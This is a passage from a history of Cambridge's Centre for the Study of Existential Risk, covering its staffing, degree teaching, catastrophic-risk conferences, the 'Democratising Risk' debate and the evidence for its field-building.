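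A staff list from Connelly's term shows the effect of such end dates. It had eighteen people under "full-time staff", including Connelly, Bland and several administrators. Nine were research associates or senior research associates. Another twenty-nine people were listed as alumni. Three of the five early researchers remained (Avin, Beard and Belfield), but Mani was the only one left of the four people hired in 2020. Kemp had also left.

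Some turnover is normal in a research centre, because junior posts are supposed to lead to better ones. Twenty of the twenty-nine had also kept the title of research affiliate, so CSER had not lost touch with them. But a small centre that covers pandemics, volcanoes, AI and nuclear war may have only one or two people on each subject, so it can lose a whole line of work when a contract ends.

Ó hÉigeartaigh was also among the alumni. When Connelly took over, Ó hÉigeartaigh had planned to stay at CSER and concentrate on the governance and safety of AI. He now does that work as director of the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme, according to its profile of him, *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ph.D*. As had happened on a larger scale with CFI, one of CSER's leaders left to work on AI in a separately named programme, though he stayed at the university.

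### Hiring people to teach

The degree changed the kind of person CSER looked for. In September 2024 it sought two assistant professors to lead the course, which the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)* (2024) called the first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies anywhere. Applicants needed experience teaching and designing postgraduate courses, and they had eleven days to apply. Those appointed would teach risk assessment methods, complex systems modelling and policy, and do their own research.

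The course director is Alexandru Marcoci, who studies methods for managing long-term risks, particularly from AI and other new technologies, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Alexandru Marcoci*. Charlotte Hammer, who works on health security, also became an assistant professor, according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, from the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). Marcoci had been a senior research associate at CSER, and Hammer had been an affiliate. The degree let CSER bring back or promote people who already knew the subject, which it had often been unable to do with research grants.

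By early 2026 the university wanted another assistant professor to help teach the degree. Its job advertisement, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, described the degree as "popular". That is some evidence that the course was doing well, but job advertisements are written to attract applicants, and this one gave no student numbers. The new post had funding for three years and the original two had funding for four, so the teachers whose course was supposed to justify a permanent director were also on fixed terms.

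Of the early researchers, Avin had become an assistant research professor by 2026, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People*. Beard had moved to an affiliate position at the institute and published a book, *Existential Hope*, in autumn 2025, according to the Foresight Institute's *SJ Beard*. CSER was still using grants to hire researchers for fixed terms. In August 2026 it was looking for a researcher on environmental risks, funded by the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment until 30 September 2028, according to CSER's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*.

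## The Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk and the building of a research field

CSER had only one or two researchers on each subject, so it needed help from people elsewhere. Many of them, such as climate scientists and arms-control specialists, had studied a single danger for years without calling it an existential risk. In 2016 CSER started the Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR) to bring them together, and it has scheduled the conference for every second year since.

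In its announcement, CSER used Tallinn's phrase "xrisk ecosystem" for the researchers and others, inside and outside universities, who shared an interest in the hazards of powerful new technology, and called them "a thriving community". In another version, on the website of the research centre Cambridge Global Food Security (2016), they were "a thriving set of communities" who still had much to learn from one another. The second description was probably more accurate, since people who worried about AI, pathogens and ecosystems had different training and few reasons to meet.

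| Date | Place | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 12–14 December 2016 | Clare College | Machine intelligence, damage to the earth's systems, bioengineering |
| 17–18 April 2018 | Jesus College | Problems of impact, evidence, scope and communication |
| 16–19 November 2020 | Online | Rees's *Our Final Century* and the growth of the field since |
| 19–21 April 2022 | Jesus College and online | Future risks, real catastrophes, global solutions |
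| 17–18 September 2024 | Central Cambridge | Emerging hazards, systemic risk, disaster planning, international governance, history |
| 17–18 September 2026 (as planned) | Magdalene College | Governing the risks from climate breakdown, technology and AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics |

### The six conferences

The first conference had the subtitle "Managing Emerging Risks – Where Next?", according to PreventionWeb's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2016* (2016). It was part of the first Templeton project, and the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored it. Each day was devoted to one hazard, and speakers covered what experts understood about it, how academics, companies and governments had dealt with it, and what to do next. The speakers included Toby Walsh, an AI professor from New South Wales, the Oxford climate physicist Tim Palmer, and Rowan Douglas of the insurance broker Willis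 Towers Watson.

In 2018 CSER stopped dividing the conference by hazard. CSER's *Introduction to the 2018 Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2019) lists four problems in studying such rare events: how to judge whether the work has any effect, what counts as evidence, how broadly to define the subject, and how to talk about it. Templeton funded the conference again, and the Hauser-Raspe Foundation added money for workshops, according to CSER's *CCCR 2018*. CSER invited around eighty people. Tamsin Edwards, a climate scientist, asked how soon the "ice apocalypse" would come, and Peter Ho spoke about "black elephants", large dangers that everybody can see and nobody deals with. One participant wrote in a blog post, *Outside Jesus College, Cambridge, April 2018* (2018), that the conference was reassuring because people discussed such a grim subject so openly and analytically.

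CSER planned the third conference for 6–7 April 2020 but postponed it when Covid-19 spread. CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2020* (2020) gives the title as "2020 Hindsight: Our Final Century Revisited". The conference went ahead online that November with support from the second Templeton grant, and CSER kept it small and invitation-only so that participants could still talk to one another. Rees gave the keynote. One of the seven sessions, on the chances of a global catastrophe, was called "50/50", roughly the chance Rees had given of a collapse or worse this century. Other speakers included Lindley Johnson of NASA and Ndidi Nwaneri of the International Development Ethics Association.

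Anyone could attend the 2022 conference online, and CSER used it partly to present the results of the second Templeton project. A whole day was about disasters that had already happened, with talks on the Fukushima nuclear accident, AIDS and Covid-19 (CSER, 2022). CSER also brought in more people from government and international bodies, including Joachim Isacsson, a Swedish marine who worked on long-range forecasts at the British Ministry of Defence, and Jenty Kirsch-Wood, who analysed global risks for the United Nations disaster office. Oliver Letwin, a former British cabinet minister, spoke about planning for catastrophe.

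The 2024 conference sold out. The programme, CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024* (2024), opens with a keynote on whether people were doing a better job of staying "safe and alive", given by Mami Mizutori, who had led the same UN office. Later speakers discussed how New Zealand would fare after a nuclear war elsewhere and how Himalayan villages could cope with floods.

For 2026, CSER planned to focus on governance. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR), 17-18 September 2026* (2026), tickets cost £120, or £60 for students. C2D3's *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a notice from Cambridge's data science centre, lists a session on geopolitics and nuclear weapons alongside others on climate, technology and pandemics. It also advertises a few bursaries and a chance for everyone with a poster to give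 a five-minute talk. No account of how the conference went seems to have appeared since.

### How the subject widened

In 2013 Price had defined existential risk as coming from human technology, leaving out natural disasters. The conferences moved away from this definition fairly soon. Ecosystems and climate had their own day in 2016, natural disasters had a session in 2020, and three of the twenty-four "lightning talks" in 2022 were about volcanoes. For 2024 CSER asked for work on "slow-moving disasters" such as antimicrobial resistance and pollution, which had rarely come up in discussions of global catastrophe.

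AI took up less of the programme as a result. It had one of the three days in 2016, but only two of the twenty-five talks in the main sessions of 2024 had AI in their titles. Eight of the thirty posters did, so there was still interest in it. Tallinn had hoped that the other subjects would draw people towards AI, but at the conferences AI became one subject among many.

The case for widening the research came partly out of the first conference. According to CSER, Currie edited a special issue of the journal *Futures* with fifteen papers, many of them first presented there. *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats*, the introduction by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, says that the wish to broaden the research was a key motive for both the conference and the issue. It says that most existing work dealt with "knock out" events such as an asteroid strike or a hostile superintelligence.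 In one of the papers, Liu, Lauta and Maas argued for also studying "boring apocalypses", in which civilisation wears down slowly through many connected failures.

Research on mass extinctions suggests that asteroids or bursts of volcanic activity were so destructive only because living communities had already lost much of their resilience. If human societies work in the same way, researchers who study only the triggering event will miss much of what makes it catastrophic. Avin and several colleagues therefore proposed classifying risks by which critical systems fail and how the failure spreads. Under this approach, a pandemic and a cyberattack might share a weak point.

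In another paper in the issue, researchers on Europe's Human Brain Project argued that speculation about general AI was premature and distracted from more pressing problems with simpler machines. That judgement looks poor in hindsight. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh drew the milder lesson that too much attention to some risks can hide others, and replied that studying different kinds "needn't be a zero-sum game". That may be true for a whole field, but it is harder to believe for a centre with about nine researchers and a two-day conference, because each new subject takes a post or a slot from another.

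They also admitted that it might be hard to say where the field ends. The Himalayan floods are a fair example, because a local flood is not a global catastrophe and many other institutes study floods. But a method for tracing how one failure leads to the next may well be useful for larger disasters.

### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

The fullest argument for changing the field came from Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER, who published a long critique, *Democratising Risk*, on 28 December 2021. They argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. CSER's conferences had already been widening for five years, but the paper gave reasons for going much further.

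They criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they traced mainly to Nick Bostrom's early papers. It combines the beliefs of three groups. Transhumanists see value in humans becoming something more than human. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, so they count each additional happy life as a gain. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, people should choose whatever has the best effects on the far future.

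These beliefs affect what counts as an existential risk. Bostrom includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. On that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would agree. In their 2024 revision they cited a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the wider family of views that includes utilitarianism. They acknowledged that an unpopular view may still be right, but thought it risky to rely on such a view alone when the subject is everyone's fate.

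Cremer and Kemp also criticised how researchers in the field assess risk. They thought it was a mistake to ask whether climate change could kill everyone by itself. Specialists in natural disasters consider the hazard along with how many people are exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are, and what harm the response might do. One of their examples is a scheme to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The scheme might cause no catastrophe while it ran, but if a nuclear war stopped it for long enough, the warming it had been preventing would occur very fast, when people were least able to cope.

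Cremer and Kemp's most serious charge was that warnings of extinction could help governments to take dangerous powers, because almost any measure can look justified when the survival of the species is at stake. The United States, for example, had responded to the threat of nuclear war by greatly increasing secrecy and giving the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also asked why scholars who blamed new technology for most of the danger so seldom proposed banning any of it. Many of these scholars preferred "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp suspected that a ban would often be easier, and pointed to a 1976 treaty that seems to have curtailed research on using weather as a weapon.

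They wanted researchers to state their assumptions, to separate the science of catastrophes from the ethics of which futures are worth having, and to let many more people decide which risks to take.

Rubi, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote the most detailed public reply. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors fund much of the field. Cremer (2021), *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, had described the paper's reception on the forum. Rubi thought the paper described the techno-utopian approach accurately but took on too much and left out the other side's answers. Cremer and Kemp had called it "unclear" why anyone would prefer differential development to a ban, as if nobody had given a reason. One obvious reason is that a ban may fail if a single country ignores it, while a better vaccine would still work.

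Rubi also complained that they hadn't mentioned how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. This is a strong objection, because the people with the most to lose from extinction can't vote. A commenter in the same discussion objected to the suggestion that a future without industry might be acceptable, and said a future in which nearly half of children died young would be abhorrent.

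Cremer answered Rubi that the paper was meant to list open questions, like a research agenda, and that nobody expected the field's best-known texts to deal with every objection. Rubi responded that pointing out bad assumptions *is* a way of arguing against a view, which seems right. But Cremer had a point about the double standard, and it was fair to ask for better evidence before governments adopted differential development as policy.

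Cremer and Kemp have the stronger argument about definitions. A researcher can study how a pandemic might cause a collapse without first deciding whether humanity ought to settle other galaxies. The case for choosing research democratically is less convincing. In 2012 few voters would have put AI near the top of a list of dangers, and CSER could start work on it because Price and Tallinn didn't need majority support. Cremer and Kemp also used AI as their main example of a risk that scholars favoured because they could tell a more complete story about it. AI has since progressed so quickly that it is a poor example, though that progress has made their question about bans more urgent.

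Cremer also wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper for fear of offending donors. Several funders replied that they would not hold such criticism against anybody, and one wrote that whoever had given the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The donors may never have threatened anyone, but the field still has a problem if scholars who depend on a handful of donors censor themselves by guessing what those donors want.

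Ó hÉigeartaigh had commented on a draft. By Cremer's account, he called it polemical and suggested focusing on one part. In the discussion, he wrote only that he had not read the final version and imagined it was greatly improved. CSER does not seem to have punished Kemp, who gave a talk and led a workshop at the 2022 conference. In September 2024, two weeks before that year's conference, the revised paper appeared as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, a collection by researchers in and around CSER. The conference had sessions on systemic risk and on disaster planning, much as Cremer and Kemp had recommended, but nothing in the programme gave the public a say in what researchers should study.

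### How good is the evidence that CSER built a field?

CSER (2020) names field-building as one of its three main goals, along with research and influencing policy. The University of Cambridge makes the strongest claim that CSER succeeded at this in its case study for the 2021 national assessment. British universities write these studies to show that their research has made a difference outside academia, and the results affect how much public money they receive.

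The university reported that CSER had organised two international conferences and more than 35 expert workshops, and had received over 60 visitors. One workshop, held with FHI, led to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. One visitor, Amritha Jayanti, spent the summer of 2019 at CSER, wrote a report on autonomous weapons with Avin, and then got a position at Harvard. The university also listed organisations that CSER had influenced, including the Future of Life Institute, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the Global Challenges Foundation, which had commissioned two reports from CSER.

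In a paper for the *Futures* issue, Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, and two co-authors proposed an all-party parliamentary group for future generations. Such groups are informal, bring together MPs and peers who share an interest, and have no power to make law. Jones and her co-authors launched the group in January 2018, and CSER provided its secretariat for the first year. The group held five events on technological risks and began an inquiry into long-term thinking in policymaking. John Bird, a member of the House of Lords, became its co-chair in 2019 and led a campaign for a Future Generations Bill. CSER advised on the drafting.

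The coordinator of the group said the group would not exist without CSER's research, and Bird said much the same of the campaign and the draft bill. This is believable, because the people who made the proposal also set up the group. It is less clear what the group achieved. The university mentioned advice to civil servants and references in parliamentary debates, but no change in the law.

Six of the twelve items of supporting evidence in the case study are testimonials. They have some value because the witnesses knew what CSER had done for them, but the university chose the witnesses, and some were close to the centre. The coordinator belonged to the group's secretariat. The president of the Future of Life Institute vouched for CSER's influence on the institute, a charity that Tallinn had co-founded and that gave CSER money.

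Some of the credit the university gave CSER looks too generous. It wrote that OpenAI delayed publishing some results in 2019 "in accordance with the CSER recommendation" in the report on malicious uses. The supporting testimonial came from the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons for the delay. The university also counted a conversation between Dasgupta and the Pope after a Vatican workshop in May 2014, and linked the workshop to the Pope's 2015 letter on climate change. CSER had no research team in 2014, so any influence was probably due more to Dasgupta than to the centre.

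A list of activities also cannot show what would have happened without CSER. FHI was years older, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute dates from 2011, and the Global Challenges Foundation started in the same year as CSER. By 2018, according to Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Harvard and universities in Copenhagen, Gothenburg and Warwick had courses or workshops that covered existential risk. CSER surely helped the field grow, but the field had begun before CSER was founded.

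The conference programmes may be better evidence, because they show who else was doing the work. In 2022 CSER's own researchers and affiliates gave most of the shorter talks on the main programme, partly because they had a project to present. In 2024 they gave only two of the twenty-five talks in the main sessions. Speakers from elsewhere, including Stockholm University, a New Zealand research company and a global risk observatory that works on Latin America, gave the rest.

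It was easier to find speakers for the conference than long-term jobs in the field. Cremer and Kemp observed that most of the field was in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. FHI closed five months before the 2024 conference. Anders Sandberg had spoken in 2020 as an Oxford researcher, but when he returned in 2024 for a panel on the field's recent history, he was working at an institute in Stockholm.
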